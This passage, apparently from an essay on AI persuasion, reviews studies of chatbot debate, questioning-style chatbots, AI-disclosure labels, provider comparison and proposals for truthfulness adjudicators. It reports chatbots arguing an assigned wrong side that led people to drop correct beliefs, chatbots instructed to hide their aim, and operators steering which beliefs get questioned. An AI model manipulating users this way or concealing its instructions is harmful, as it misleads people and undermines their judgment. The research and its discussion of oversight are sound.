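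Two newer experiments tested people who often started with the wrong belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge fact-checked claims. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent when they questioned two opposing chatbots, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen side. About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the single chatbot argued for the wrong one.

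*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8. The debate group started about ten points lower, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean, and 57.6 per cent isn't far above guessing. Combining several readers' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

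AI judges remain a doubtful substitute for human ones. In the 2026 experiments, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a way for weaker models to score stronger ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in those tests only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that debate did best of four oversight methods for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but all four did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

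On a moral question, nobody can easily check whether the debaters know better than the judge. In the 2025 study of moral dilemmas, the AI judge chose the same side in about 85 per cent of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, so the judge's own leaning probably decided many of the debates. The main weakness of any two-sided format is that somebody has to choose the sides, and that choice can leave out other options. For example, a debate about whether hens should have larger or smaller cages can be fair to both sides without mentioning the option of not caging hens.

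### Asking instead of arguing

A chatbot could leave out the arguments and only ask questions. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested this with a survey of 2,036 Americans in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy theory beliefs*. Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they came to believe something, without telling them they are wrong. The chatbot asked believers in a conspiracy theory for their reasons and then for their doubts. Other believers wrote down either their reasons or their doubts, without a chatbot.

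Belief fell in all three groups, by amounts that did not differ reliably. It fell about as much when people wrote down their doubts about ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, so questions of this kind seem to weaken a belief whether or not it is false. But regression to the mean could explain much of the fall, because everyone started with a rating of at least 6 out of 10 and no group answered twice without reflecting. The researchers also measured the fall only immediately afterwards.

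*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) has a better design for testing this. Before a group discussion, participants either talk for seven minutes to a neutral chatbot that asks them questions, answer three similar questions in writing, or watch an irrelevant video. An evaluator could add these three conditions to the protocol above.

Asking questions has an advantage on moral matters, because a person who works out her own reasons is less likely to be deferring to the chatbot. But an operator can still take a side by choosing which beliefs to question. A meat company would do this if its chatbot gently asked only vegetarians what makes them so sure.

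### Telling people which side the AI is on

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This probably does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that AI labels did not significantly change how persuasive written political messages were.

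Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label in live conversations about British policies. A chatbot with no label moved people 12.6 points towards its side, and one with a prominent label moved them 13.1. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read which position the chatbot would argue for, what its actual instructions were, and that it had orders to hide its aim, and they moved only 6.3 points.

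In the newest version of *Just the facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it. The study could have missed a modest difference, but the warning is unlikely to have halved the AI's effect. Perhaps people in the British experiment became suspicious because the AI had been told to hide its aim, or perhaps suspicion matters less when a chatbot presents strong evidence about a factual question. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

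Disclosure would favour sound ideas if it weakened unsound arguments more than sound ones, but the British experiment didn't test whether it does. If disclosure halves the effect of both, sound arguments keep the same relative advantage, and disclosure helps only where human conversation favours sound ideas more than chatbots do. Disclosure also relies on operators to report their instructions honestly, and people may stop noticing it once every chatbot has it.

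### Choosing between providers

A user could ask several companies' chatbots and compare the answers. If each of three chatbots is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent when they all make the same mistakes.

The nearest evidence comes from panels of AI judges in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. When seven-member panels mixed models from three companies, discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, though that fall could be chance. Minority members of these single-model panels gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the difference. None of the panels involved people choosing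 a chatbot.

Provider choice does protect users from one operator's hidden instructions, though not from a leaning that most models share.

### Who should judge the judge?

All these safeguards leave the final decision to the listener. An official body could instead check what AI systems say. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements.

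They also raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Politicians might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose rulings would then become precedents, and so turn the body that judges truth into a tool of propaganda. Even an honest body might rely on AI systems it had earlier certified as truthful, and so repeat its first mistakes for years.

Evans and colleagues reply that some rules for AI truthfulness will probably emerge anyway, so it is better to design them carefully. They would let an AI express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, such as a warning that the adjudicators would probably consider it false. Rulings, in their view, should be open to revision and based on outside evidence, not precedent. They think one group would find it harder to control several adjudicating bodies, or a decentralised system like Wikipedia or a prediction market, but accept that more bodies raise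 the chance that someone captures at least one.

The objection is stronger for moral claims because much of this reply depends on evidence. If an arbiter wrongly certifies a bridge as safe, the bridge may collapse and expose the mistake, but no such event would expose a wrong ruling that lobsters don't matter, and lobsters can't contest it. The ruling may even seem to be confirmed as chatbots repeat it and public opinion moves towards it. A prediction market can pay out on whether a law will pass but not on whether the law is just. Evans and colleagues think capture is most likely on controversial questions, and a large share of moral questions are controversial.

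The permission to dissent carries over better. An arbiter in 1780 that wrongly approved of slavery would have done less damage if every chatbot could still argue for abolition. An arbiter could also rule only on matters that both sides can check, such as whether a chatbot invented facts about lobsters or hid its instructions, and not on whether boiling lobsters is wrong.

The test protocol needs a moral standard, so the objection applies to evaluators too. If the results are published under several standards, a reader who rejects one can use another. If a government licensed only the chatbots that did well under its preferred standard, it would be using the test to decide which moral ideas are sound.
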